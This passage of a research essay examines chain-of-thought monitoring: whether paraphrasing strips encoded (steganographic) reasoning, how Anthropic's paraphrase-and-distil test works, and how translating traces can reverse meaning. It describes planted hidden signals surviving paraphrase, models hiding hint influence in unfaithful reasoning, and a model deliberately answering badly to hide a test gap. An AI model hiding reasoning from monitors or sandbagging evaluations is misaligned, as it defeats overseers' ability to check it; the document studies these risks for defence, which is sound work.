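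Reasoning traces are often far longer than a loan summary, so a paraphraser has more chances to make errors. If each summary-length passage had an independent 16% chance of a content error, a trace as long as twenty summaries would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.84²⁰) of containing at least one. At the light prompt's 3% error rate, the chance would be about 46%. Most of these errors would not change a decisive sentence, and errors in real traces may cluster rather than occur independently. Even so, an overseer should expect some changed content in long traces under either prompt.

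The light prompt was more faithful to the original summaries but less effective at removing planted signals. Anwar and colleagues had planted a signal in each of the six sets of summaries, and the light prompt fully removed only one of them. The heavy prompt weakened four but barely affected the other two, because those were carried by the summaries' meaning, which any faithful paraphrase preserves.

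These results are consistent with the 2023 Redwood finding that paraphrasing usually left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, since each planted signal carried only one bit. That one bit still determined the correct decision, so whether a small remaining capacity is acceptable depends on what a model could do with it.

### Which model paraphrases, and how much it sees at once

A paraphraser has to be capable enough to handle long texts. Roger found it very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to paraphrase them, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Anthropic paraphrased Claude Opus 4.8's traces with Claude Sonnet 4, an older and much weaker model. That fits Roger and Greenblatt's preference for a weaker paraphraser, though they also warned against too wide a gap in capability.

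A paraphraser from the same family as the original model may share its unusual ways of encoding information. Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to encode its reasoning and found that ordinary GPT-4.1 models recovered more information from the encoded text than GPT-5 models did. They suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's reasoning, but add that GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. An overseer could reduce the risk by paraphrasing with a model from another developer. The loan experiment used the same base model to write and paraphrase the summaries, so its results do not show how much difference this would make.

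Another option is to train a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues did this with a small model and a simple task, in which the original model tracked a series of coin flips but described them in terms an outside reader could not follow. They rewarded the paraphraser for making the trace as useful to an outside model as to the original one, and penalised it if the original model then did worse. Paraphrasing made the trace much more useful to the outside model and only slightly less useful to the original one. Without the reward for helping the outside model, the paraphraser mostly copied the text.

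In the published sample, the trained paraphraser also dropped the reason for each step. For each flip, the original trace recorded whether the coin landed on the same side as before or the opposite side, and then gave the result. The paraphrase gave only the results. The rewards depended on the final answer, so nothing encouraged the paraphraser to keep the reasons, which may be the most important part for a monitor. A paraphrase that kept "I'll delete the folder" but lost "because nobody will notice" would still predict the model's action, but the monitor wouldn't see the motive.

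The overseer also has to decide how much of a trace the paraphraser sees at once. Roger mainly gave it the whole trace and had it continue where it left off if it ran out of space. In a variant, the paraphraser worked through the trace in separate chunks under a slightly different prompt. The resulting style was less consistent, and models trained on the chunked paraphrases were slightly less accurate. Part of the difference may come from bad paraphrases, because Roger discarded paraphrases with large changes in length only when the paraphraser saw the whole trace.

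Paraphrasing a whole trace at once probably causes different errors from paraphrasing it in chunks. Given the whole trace, a paraphraser may shorten the text or drop a section, as happened even with one short loan summary. A single chunk may not show who "they" refers to, or that its opening sentence continues a hypothetical from the previous chunk. Including the earlier text as context, but asking for a rewrite of only the current chunk, might prevent some of the resulting mistakes.

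Paraphrasing a model's reasoning as it is produced requires splitting it into chunks, because the model must continue from each rewritten part. When Roger briefly tried a version of this, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without any paraphrasing. A developer who added paraphrasing and saw a similar drop might wrongly blame lost information or hidden reasoning. The fair comparison is with a model that writes in the same blocks and continues from its own unaltered text.

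### What the paraphrase-and-distil test can establish

Anthropic now uses Roger's experiment to assess new models. Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic used the method for Claude Opus 4.6, and that no other leading developer had published a test for encoded reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi writes that Anthropic trained on paraphrased traces without losing performance and concluded from this that the model's reasoning contained no hidden communication.

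Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, with about 9,000 maths traces from reinforcement learning. It trained the base model on either the originals or Claude Sonnet 4's paraphrases, and the two versions scored very similarly on an internal maths benchmark. The traces came from an earlier version of the model, but most of the reinforcement learning was already complete by then, and Anthropic expects any encoded reasoning to emerge gradually.

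The card's section on this test is titled "Ruling out encoded reasoning in the chain-of-thought", but the conclusion is only that most of the information the model uses from its traces on maths tasks is likely to be understandable to humans. The argument relies on the assumption that paraphrasing would largely have erased any hidden information. Anthropic does not report separately checking this assumption or whether the paraphrases kept their meaning.

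Anwar and colleagues argue that either outcome of the test has more than one explanation. If the two distilled models perform equally well, there may have been no encoded reasoning, or it may have survived the paraphraser and passed into both models. The base model may also never have learned to use the encoding from the training examples, so removing it would make no difference. If the model trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed encoded reasoning, damaged ordinary content, or produced text that is harder to learn from.

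Roger had acknowledged most of these problems and had answers to some. One problem was that the base model might have failed to learn the encoding. Roger pointed out that the copy trained on original traces performed almost as well as the model that wrote them. The gap should have been larger if a hidden code had been important and the copy had not learned it.

Because some hidden reasoning could have survived paraphrasing, Roger also estimated an upper bound on its benefit. Suppose hidden reasoning adds *h* percentage points of accuracy and the paraphraser destroys a fraction *b* of that benefit. The gap between the two distilled models would be *g* = *b* × *h*, so *h* = *g* / *b*. After looking at the paraphrases, Roger thought they must have broken at least 20% of any link between wording and reasoning. That would make *h* at most five times the gap, or about 7 points. Having a chain of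 thought added more than 50 points, so hidden reasoning could account for only a small part of the benefit. Roger added that a 5-point gap on a future model would be a serious concern.

This argument depends on the 20%, which was a judgement, not a measurement. Under the light prompt adapted from Roger's, three of Anwar and colleagues' six planted signals remained perfectly readable. For signals like those, *b* would be close to zero and the calculation would set no useful limit. The estimate also multiplies sampling error by five. The stated errors do not clearly rule out a true gap of 4 points instead of 1.4, which would raise the limit to 20 points.

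Defenders can fairly reply that Anwar and colleagues made their signals unusually easy to preserve, because they used simple, consistent signals and trained a model on explicit examples of each. They accept that signals arising from reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to destroy, and that maths may offer less room to hide them than loan summaries do. Their results show that paraphrasing can leave a signal intact, but not that this happened in Anthropic's tests.

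The objection about damaged content is also weaker against Anthropic's published results. Damage would normally make the model trained on paraphrases perform worse, and Anthropic found almost no difference. Damage could have affected that finding only if something else offset it, such as wording that was easier to learn. The more serious doubt about these results is whether the paraphraser removed enough.

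Anwar and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call the steganographic gap. They first measure how much a trace helps the model that wrote it to answer some question, compared with having no trace. They then measure how much the same trace helps a trusted model that does not know any private code. The gap is the difference between these two gains:

gap = (writer's score with the trace − writer's score without it) − (trusted reader's score with the trace − trusted reader's score without it)

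A positive gap suggests that the trace contains something only the writer can use, though it may also mean that the trusted model is less capable or unfamiliar with the style. On the unparaphrased loan summaries, the gap was between 27 and 52 percentage points for all six planted signals.

The same measure can test a paraphraser. If the gap closes after paraphrasing, the signal has gone, and damage that affects both models equally doesn't change the gap. In practice, the damage was not always equal. Under the heavy prompt, the gap for one signal fell to −32 points because the writer's accuracy dropped to 38%. That is well below the 50% it would get by guessing, so the new wording must have misled it. The method also needs a question with known answers, chosen in advance. A model that identifies a possible test could hide the gap by deliberately answering badly.

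An overseer concerned with meaning may find the trusted reader's half of the formula more useful than the gap itself. If the question is whether the trace should be flagged, the overseer can compare the reader's scores on the original traces and the paraphrases. Scoring the dangerous and harmless traces separately would also reveal a one-sided shift like the loan classifier's. The paraphrase-and-distil test cannot provide this information, because a model can learn maths equally well from two sets of traces that would lead a monitor to different verdicts.

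## Translating reasoning so that a monitor can read it

Suppose a company's monitor and its human reviewers work in English, but the model they oversee sometimes reasons in Chinese. The company can translate the reasoning and monitor the translation, use a monitor that reads Chinese, or require the model to reason in English. Each option can lose meaning at a different point.

| Procedure | Where meaning can get lost | Who could notice |
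|---|---|---|
| Translate the trace | Between the model's text and the monitor's copy | Someone who reads both languages and has the original |
| Use a monitor that reads the original | In the monitor's understanding of the language | A speaker of the language who reviews traces the monitor cleared |
| Require the model to reason in the monitor's language | In the model's understanding of a request written in another language | Someone who compares the trace with the original request |

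No published study appears to have compared a monitor's verdicts on original reasoning traces with its verdicts on translations of them. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measure whether a model answers maths and science questions correctly.

### Translating the trace

A translator sometimes has to resolve an ambiguity in the original. Chinese can omit the word for "if", so 用户同意，我就删日志 can mean "If the user agrees, I'll delete the logs" or "The user agrees, so I'll delete the logs." If the translator wrongly picks the second reading, the monitor sees an approval instead of a condition and may clear a deletion that nobody authorised. The rest of the trace often shows which reading is right, which is a reason to give the translator the whole trace.

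Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, came closest to testing this directly. They made a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reason about 250 grade-school maths problems in ten languages besides English, and translated the traces into English with Google Translate. They gave the model each problem with either the original trace or the translation, and had it answer immediately. When the problem was in English, translating the trace changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points in any language. Accuracy went from 87% to 86% with Chinese traces, from 76% to 73% with Japanese ones and from 41% to 37% with Telugu ones.

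This test could easily miss a translation that reverses a sentence's meaning. A maths trace usually ends by stating its answer, and translation tends to leave digits unchanged, so the model can copy the answer without following the argument. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace. The same model gave the altered number as its answer in 26% of cases in English and 50% to 63% in nine of the other languages. A translation that lost several negations but kept the last line could still score well.

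*Isolating the Language Shell* (Kwon, Jang and colleagues, 2026) checked the content of translations more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated maths solutions from English into Korean, Chinese and German. GPT-4o, acting as judge, detected no additions or omissions in at least 98.8% of the pairs it examined. But these were tidy solutions to easy problems, written by a model prompted to act as a maths tutor. The researchers also discarded the roughly 4% of problems for which any version had a wrong or unreadable final answer. They translated out of English, whereas an overseer will usually translate into it.

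Their prompt does include an instruction for the translator to reproduce the same steps in the same order and never to solve the problem again or correct the reasoning. This instruction is worth copying because a translator that fixes a model's mistake hides it from the monitor.

Real reasoning traces are often messy, with false starts and second thoughts. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They say that a translator given a chain of thought returns "a tidy summary", and they avoided this problem by having models solve each question afresh in Greek.

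The paper doesn't measure how often translation removes backtracking. Its closest evidence is a set of explanations translated into Greek, which scored 0.27 on a scale that gives higher scores mainly for backtracking and checking. New Greek traces for the same questions scored 0.68. But people wrote the original explanations to justify answers they already knew, so there was probably little backtracking for the translation to remove. The claim is still plausible for real traces, and it matters for monitoring. If a model considers forging an approval and then drops the idea, a tidy summary might leave that out and include only what the model did next.

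When a translated trace reads badly, a reviewer also has to work out whether the problem came from the translation or the model's original reasoning. In languages with little training data, it is often the original reasoning. With Swahili traces and English questions, Zhao and colleagues' model answered correctly 33% of the time from the original traces and 35% from the translations, so translation had not caused the low accuracy.

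They also measured how consistently a larger, 32-billion-parameter version answered the same question in different languages. It mostly reasoned in the language of the question. Of the general-knowledge questions it answered correctly in English or German, it answered 80% correctly in both. For English and Yoruba, the figure was 20%. An overseer should therefore not assume that a model's Yoruba traces have the same content as its English traces, or that a monitor tested on traces in one language will work on traces in the other.

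### Using a monitor that reads the original

A multilingual monitor avoids translation, but may read some languages less accurately than others. If it misreads a refusal as a plan, a reviewer has no translation in which to find the error.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how well a small model reads such traces. The researchers had GPT-4o mini count four kinds of behaviour in maths traces, including checking a result and abandoning an approach, and compared its counts with those of native speakers. Depending on the behaviour, the counts matched in 73% to 83% of cases on 30 Hindi traces and in 67% to 87% on 30 Malayalam traces. The paper does not report how often two native speakers would agree, so some of the mismatches may come from the difficulty of counting. Newer models would probably do better, but an overseer would still need to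 test the monitor separately in each language.

English-speaking reviewers still need a translation of any trace the monitor flags, but they can ask for a second translation if the first looks doubtful. To find traces the monitor wrongly cleared, the company needs people who read the original language to check a sample.

### Requiring the model to reason in the monitor's language

If the monitor reads English, this requirement may have little downside, because many models already reason in English by default. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia before fine-tuning and found no Greek reasoning in 1,000 traces, even when the question was in Greek.

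Telling a model to reason in another language often fails. When Zhao and colleagues told the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to reason in French, only 5% of its sentences were French. When they wrote the first sentence of the reasoning in French and let the model continue, the share rose to 97%, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed. In other languages, the same technique can lower accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 2% to 96% Swahili, but its accuracy fell from 48% to 24%.

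Developers can also set the reasoning language through training. One of Kwon and colleagues' small models wrote 98% of its reasoning in Korean when given Korean questions, but less than 1% after fine-tuning on about 7,200 English solutions. A trained reasoning language can be hard to override later. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their models to reason in the language of the question. The models did so about 98% of the time, but followed an explicit instruction to think in English less than half the time. Reinforcement learning raised compliance by 9.1 points, short of the target the researchers had set in advance.

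Requiring a model to reason in a language other than English can make it much less capable. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave models competition maths problems in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the problem. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, reasoning in the language of the problem lowered accuracy by an average of 28.8 percentage points. When it reasoned this way, it did no better in any of the nine languages than a 7-billion-parameter version working entirely in English.

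The penalty was smaller on general-knowledge questions, which needed shorter reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model even did better on these when it reasoned in Chinese and French than in English. Barua and colleagues think the length of the reasoning explains the smaller penalty. If so, the penalty would probably be large for an agent working through a long task.

#### When the model misreads the request

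A model that reasons in English about a Hindi request has to understand the Hindi first. Saji and colleagues give an example in which a man exchanges letters with three pen pals. In the Hindi question, he writes two letters a week to each of them, but the model, reasoning in English, interpreted this as two letters in total and answered 2 hours instead of 3. When it reasoned in Hindi, it got the answer right.

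They then used GPT-4o mini to estimate how often this kind of error occurred among the wrong answers of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, when it reasoned in English.

| Questions | Wrong answers blamed on mistranslation |
|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, low-resource languages | 77% |
| Grade-school maths, high-resource languages | 30% |
| Expert-level science (range across language groups) | 33–44% |

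These are shares of the wrong answers only, and reasoning in English generally produced fewer wrong answers. The judge agreed with native speakers in 77% of 150 test cases. The true shares may be lower than the table shows, because the judge only had to check whether the reasoning omitted or mistranslated anything in the question, not whether that caused the wrong answer.

Barua and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the most serious mistake in each wrong answer from a 70-billion-parameter model. Misunderstandings of the problem and calculation slips together accounted for about 30% of wrong answers, whether the model reasoned in English or in the language of the problem. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning in the user's language would prevent these misreadings. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and Barua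 and colleagues set harder maths problems.

This kind of error is hard for a monitor to detect because the trace is an accurate record of the model's misunderstanding. If a user writes in Hindi that the agent must keep the logs and the agent misreads this, it may write in its trace, in fluent English and without a translator, "The user wants the logs deleted." A monitor that reads only the trace will conclude that the user authorised the deletion. The monitor also needs the original request, and if it reads only English, a system other than the agent should translate that request.

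### Reasoning that misleads in any language

Even a perfect translation cannot reveal an influence that the model left out of its trace. In *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (May 2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models in 13 languages for this problem by adding misleading hints to multiple-choice questions. A simple hint pointed directly to a wrong answer. A complex one told the model to calculate the answer from (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder when K + Q is divided by 4, without specifying K and Q.

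When models chose the hinted answer, their reasoning was unfaithful in 95.9% of cases on average, meaning it hid, distorted or rationalised the hint's influence. The problem was worst in low-resource languages. The researchers also tracked the probabilities that models assigned to each answer and found that models often favoured the hinted answer within the first 15% of their text.

The 95.9% figure measures how honestly models explain their answers, not how often translations were wrong or monitors missed a problem. In one published example, the reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reaches answer A and rejects the hint as nonsense, but the model then gives the user C. An accurate translation would preserve this misleading reasoning, though a monitor could catch the problem in any language by comparing the reasoning with the final answer.

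Another example would be easier to catch from the trace alone. Qwen3-32B also works out that the answer is A. It then remarks that K and Q are undefined, so it has to choose values, and it picks ones that lead to C, the hinted answer. Onyame and colleagues count this as unfaithful because the calculation only rationalises the hint. But the trace shows that the model invented the values, and a monitor could flag that if the translation keeps the remark. Onyame and colleagues attribute 67% of the failures to invented procedures of this general kind. The traces may therefore give a monitor more evidence than the 95.9% suggests, and a careless translation could remove it.

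Dhoot's *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a more reassuring result from 11 models. The models often followed simple hints without admitting it, but they followed hints that required calculation at close to the baseline rate. This is compatible with Onyame and colleagues' finding, because their measure covers only the cases where a model follows the hint. A model that follows a complex hint on two questions out of 100 and conceals it both times would score 100%. Onyame and colleagues also found that complex hints led fewer models to the hinted answer.

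### Is a trace in the wrong language illegible?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores the legibility of a reasoning trace from 0 to 4. A trace gets 0 if it is gibberish or if it leaves the prompt's language. The language rule is based on the assumption that the first person to monitor a trace is the user who wrote the prompt, and that this user has no translation tool. A separate coverage score measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. In the paper's example, a complete German solution to an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

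One could object that a score of 0 is too strict because a competent translator could make the German solution readable. This objection is strong when a company monitors traces centrally. If the question is in Swahili, a clear Swahili trace gets full marks and an English trace gets 0, even though an English-speaking monitor can read only the English one.

The strict rule flags unexpected language switches and avoids relying on translation, which can introduce errors, especially in languages that translation systems handle poorly. But an overseer can't tell from a score of 0 whether the text is nonsense or just written in German. It would be more useful to record the language of the trace, whether that language was expected, and how well someone competent in it can follow the reasoning. The paper allows for a future version that accepts any widely used language.

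The choice made little difference in the paper's tests, where DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched into Chinese but still averaged 99.2% of the maximum legibility score. Those tests used hard benchmark questions and counted only correct answers, so they may understate how often models switch languages in ordinary use.

### Mixed languages and odd vocabulary

Some traces change language partway through. When Barua and colleagues tried to make a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reason in Japanese, it often switched to Chinese, and only about 25% of its responses met their language requirement. A smaller maths model usually wrote a few sentences in the required language and then switched to English.

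A translator that treats the whole trace as Japanese may misread the Chinese parts, because the two languages share many characters but sometimes use them differently. For example, 工作 means "work" in Chinese, but in Japanese it can mean manoeuvring behind the scenes, so a harmless remark about work could look like a plot.

Checking the main language of a trace will not reliably prevent this. Barua and colleagues required at least 90% of a response to be in the right language, which could leave about 1,000 words of another language in a 10,000-word trace. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that an overall proportion can miss a short switch in the middle of a trace. They labelled the language of each sentence by hand in about 150 traces per test condition. A translation system could label sentences automatically and mark each switch in the monitor's copy.

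Odd vocabulary is harder to translate because a model may use an ordinary word in a private sense, and the translator will probably choose the ordinary meaning. The translation may then be wrong, and it will look more normal than the original. The legibility scorer in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gave much lower scores when the researchers replaced words with nonsensical alternatives but kept the grammar. It might have missed the problem if a translator had first turned the nonsense into sensible English. An overseer should therefore score the legibility of the original, and tell the translator to leave any term it cannot interpret untranslated and add a note.

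Schulz suggests training a translator for encoded reasoning. It would start as a copy of the reasoning model and learn to turn that model's chain of thought into text a monitor can read. A copy is more likely than an outside translator to understand the model's private vocabulary. The set-up also includes an earlier version of the model, from before it could have learned any encoding.

However, nobody could check the translation by reading the original, and the copy might leave out whatever the original model had learned to conceal. The earlier version could help test whether the translation contains enough to reach the same answer. As with Anwar and colleagues' trained paraphraser, that test would not show whether the translation preserved the model's motives.

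## How often translation reverses meaning

Nobody appears to have measured how often translation reverses the meaning of sentences in reasoning traces. The best available figures come from news articles, fiction and hospital documents. Most of them cover a broader category than reversals a reader wouldn't notice, such as all mishandled negations or all errors that might harm a patient. They are therefore mostly upper limits, and some are probably far above the true reversal rate.

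### Earlier translation systems

Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, investigated whether negation makes a sentence harder to translate. They compared human ratings of translations, with and without negation, by systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 WMT news translation tasks. These systems were neural networks built specifically for translation. When translating from Turkish to English, the best system's average rating was 69% lower on negated sentences than on all sentences. It was 60% lower from Lithuanian, but higher from Finnish and Kazakh.

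The percentages make the differences sound worse than they are. On the rating scale, 0 is an annotator's average score and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The Turkish rating fell from 0.045 to 0.014, which is hardly any difference, while the Lithuanian rating fell from 0.234 to 0.093. A low rating also doesn't show what went wrong. Hossain and colleagues describe four kinds of error in negated sentences but don't count how often each occurs. Some of these errors leave most of the meaning intact, but one example reverses it. In the original sentence, a lawyer wants a court to overturn a "verdict of not guilty", and in the translation the lawyer wants a conviction lifted.

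Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, came closer to measuring an inversion rate. They trained transformer models solely for translation and checked by hand how the models translated several hundred negations in each language direction. The Chinese test used Sherlock Holmes stories. A translation counted as correct if it kept the meaning, even if it contained no negative word.

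The models translated 95.7% of negations correctly from English to German, 94.8% from German to English, 93.4% from English to Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese to English. Not all of the roughly 4% to 8% that went wrong were reversals, because Tang and colleagues also counted a negation as wrong if the model kept the "not" but mistranslated the word it applied to. That was the most common error from German to English. In the other three directions, the most common error was leaving the negation out, which happened to 2.5% of negations from English to German.

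Leaving out a negation often reverses the meaning of a sentence. In one example, the Chinese for "unhappily" was literally "not fortunate", but the model dropped the "not" and wrote "fortunately". A translation can also keep the negation and still get the meaning wrong, as when the models turned "spare no expense" into Chinese for not spending money.

Tang and colleagues' models were also more likely to drop a negation than to add one. The researchers gave their English-to-Chinese model a correct translation and a copy with the opposite meaning, made by deleting or inserting a negation, and recorded which one the model scored as more probable. It scored the wrong translation higher in 7.9% of cases with a deleted negation, but in only 1.0% of cases with an inserted one. This bias could cause a monitor to raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, since losing a "not" can turn a refusal into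 a plan or a missing approval into a granted one.

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 647 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions through Google Translate, which had recently switched to a neural system. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English, and clinicians compared them with the originals. They found that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese sentences contained an error that could cause patients significant harm. These figures include omissions, wrong terms and garbled doses as well as reversed meanings.

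At least one of the errors reversed the meaning of a sentence, and it involved no negation word. A doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning the patient should stop taking it for now. The Chinese translation was an instruction to keep taking it. If an agent writes "hold the migration until the owner replies", a translator could reverse its plan in the same way.

### Small current models

Nguyen and colleagues provide the most direct figures for current language models. They tested six open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on 216 sentences, each in an affirmative and a negated version. The models translated from English into French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and from those languages into English. GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether the main clause of each translation was affirmative or negated. All six models kept the original polarity in at least 97% of translations from English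 and at least 93% of translations into English.

The remaining 3% and 7% are upper limits on how often the models reversed a main clause, assuming the judge was right. Nguyen and colleagues also counted a clause as a failure if the judge labeled it "missing", for example because the model had refused or answered in the wrong language, or "unclear", because it was ambiguous what the negation applied to. A missing clause may be a serious error, but it isn't a reversal, and a reader would easily notice a refusal or the wrong language.

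These limits do not cover subordinate clauses. If a model wrote "I'll delete the folder, although compliance has not approved it" and the translation dropped the "not", the test would still count the polarity as preserved, because the main clause would remain affirmative.

Their results on a simpler set of sentences show that a raw failure count can overstate the problem. The six models each translated 100 short negated Chinese sentences into English, and a program checked each translation for a negation word. It found none in 49 of the 600 translations, an apparent failure rate of 8%. But 44 of those 49 (89.8%) used valid antonyms or negative prefixes, such as "unclear" for "not clear". The other five, 0.8% of the total, were possible inversions.

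These models would probably reverse the meaning of harder text more than 0.8% of the time, because the sentences were about as simple as "He is not satisfied with the train." But an overseer could use a much more capable translator than a 12-billion-parameter model.

### Evidence on larger models

Studies of hospital documents suggest that language models now translate somewhat more accurately than Google Translate. Khoong's *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate for Translation* found that an OpenAI GPT model's Chinese translations of 50 real discharge instructions were 94.6% accurate, compared with 89.5% for Google Translate. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate were both accurate on at least 90% of sentences in Spanish and Chinese, but less accurate in Russian. These figures set only a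 loose upper limit on how often translation reverses meaning, because a wrong drug name and a reversed instruction both count as inaccurate.

Legal translation would be a useful comparison because laws contain many prohibitions. *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems* (Singh, Kumar and Ekbal, 2025) compared systems on 5,000 English legal sentences and found Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 among the best in human evaluation. But a ranking by overall quality doesn't show how often even the best system changes "shall not" to "shall".

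Detailed error annotation often has the same limitation. Thellmann and colleagues had professional linguists label errors in DeepL's translations of test questions as major or minor, and as errors of accuracy or fluency. A reversed sentence would get the same label as many other serious mistranslations. Translation errors were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in models' accuracy on the questions, but that figure covers errors of every kind.

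In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a language model translated Korean psychiatric notes into English, and the researchers sorted its errors into misinterpretations, omissions and additions. A reversal of meaning could fall into any of these categories, because dropping a "not" is an omission, inserting one is an addition, and choosing an antonym is a misinterpretation.

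One recent study, *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating them. Eight radiologists checked DeepL's English translations of German radiology reports, and the researchers separately compared a range of translation systems, including GPT-5.1. For a few representative systems, they sorted the errors on 30 reports into clinical categories, including one for negation and uncertainty. Errors in this category occurred, but less often than errors in terminology, anatomy or diagnosis. They can't be used to calculate how often meaning was reversed, because the category combines reversed findings with changes such as "possible" becoming "definite".

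Seibold and colleagues also found that the radiologists tended to correct the same text, but their scores for translation quality agreed barely more than would be expected by chance (0.078 out of 1). Reported rates of "serious" errors may therefore depend heavily on who does the grading.

Some studies found no errors of the relevant kind, but they were too small to rule out rare errors. If someone checks *n* sentences and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, reported five potentially harmful errors for Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate and none for ChatGPT-4. But they tested each tool on only four short instructions in three languages, or about 70 translated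 sentences, so ChatGPT-4 could still make potentially harmful errors in up to about 4% of sentences.

In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked 15 translations by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini for swaps between left and right, an error that closely resembles an inversion. They found none, but with so few translations, the true rate could be as high as 18% of reports. They also instructed the models to preserve left and right exactly, which may have helped. An overseer could give a translator a similar instruction about negations.

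A reasonable working assumption is that a strong current model reverses the meaning of 0.1% to 1% of negated sentences when translating from Chinese or German into English. The upper end is slightly above 0.8%, the highest rate consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' results for much smaller models on easy sentences. The lower end is a guess. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 negated sentences without finding a reversal, which no published study appears to have done.

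### From sentence rates to trace rates

A low rate per sentence can still affect many traces. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being reversed, and errors occur independently, the chance that all *n* sentences survive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one inversion is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of reversal per sentence | At least one in 3 sentences | At least one in 20 | At least one in 300 |
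|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 26% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 95% |

If translation reversed the meaning of 0.1% of sentences, 26% of 300-sentence traces would contain at least one reversal. Most of these reversals would do no harm, because few sentences in a trace are decisive. At a 1% rate, a trace with 20 decisive sentences would have an 18% chance of having at least one of them reversed. But 20 is a high number. The storage-bill trace discussed earlier had three, which would lower the chance to 3%.

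The 0.1% to 1% range above applies only to negated sentences, so the overseer should count only those in *n*. If 30% of a 300-sentence trace were negated, *n* would be 90, and the chance of at least one reversed negation would be 9% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one. Inversions such as the kidney medicine error would further raise the chance of a reversed meaning, since they can occur in sentences with no negation.

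False alarms would probably far outnumber missed dangers. Suppose an overseer translates 100,000 traces, of which 100 are dangerous, and the translation reverses a decisive sentence in 3% of each group. The monitor would wrongly clear about 3 dangerous traces and wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless ones. The false alarms would take time to investigate, but investigators who compared them with the originals would learn how often the translator reverses meaning, which would give the overseer some idea of how many dangerous traces it was missing.

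#### Whether errors are independent

Translation errors may not be independent. If a translator misreads "hold" once, it will probably misread it again in the same trace. Some traces are also harder to translate than others. Suppose the average inversion rate is 0.1%, but all the inversions fall in a tenth of the traces, where the rate is 1%. Only about 9.5% of 300-sentence traces would then contain an inversion, instead of 26%. Whatever the pattern, the share of traces with an inversion cannot exceed *n* × *p*, which is 30% in this example.

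Results from *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough test of the assumption. The researchers translated 34 sets of hospital discharge instructions with Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated neural system. Professional translators graded the translations in 148 sections, an average of 4.4 per document. The table compares the share of documents that had at least one clinically important error with the share the formula predicts from the proportion of sections with such an error.

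| Language | Sections with an important error | Documents predicted to have one | Documents that had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 26% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Chinese | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Somali | 92% | Over 99% | 97% |

The formula slightly overestimates the share of affected documents in every language. Errors clustering in certain documents could explain this, but the documents' unequal lengths, from 76 to 1,177 words, could too. The shortest have only one or two sections where an error could occur, which lowers the share of affected documents even when errors are independent. The formula is a reasonable approximation for this system. It was less accurate for the human translators in the same study, whose Spanish versions had important errors in as many sections as the machine's but in only 12% of documents.

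The errors that Martos and colleagues report include omissions, unintelligible phrases and wrong words, such as "changes in poetry" for "changes in sensation". Reversals of meaning may cluster more than this mix of errors does, especially if one misunderstood phrase causes several reversals.

Inversions that cluster in the same traces would affect fewer traces but could do more harm in each. When a trace contains two refusals, neither is decisive on its own. But a translator that misreads the same phrase both times would still reverse the verdict, and the monitor would have no contradiction to notice. An overseer who counted only individually decisive sentences would underestimate this risk.

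### Whether these rates apply to reasoning traces

Reasoning traces may be easier to translate than some of the test material. Tang and colleagues' models translated one sentence at a time, while a current language model can read the whole trace before choosing between two meanings of a phrase. The model that wrote the trace also tends to restate its plan as it works, which gives the translator more evidence of what the plan means. Much of a trace may also be simple statements such as "I need to check the ticket first."

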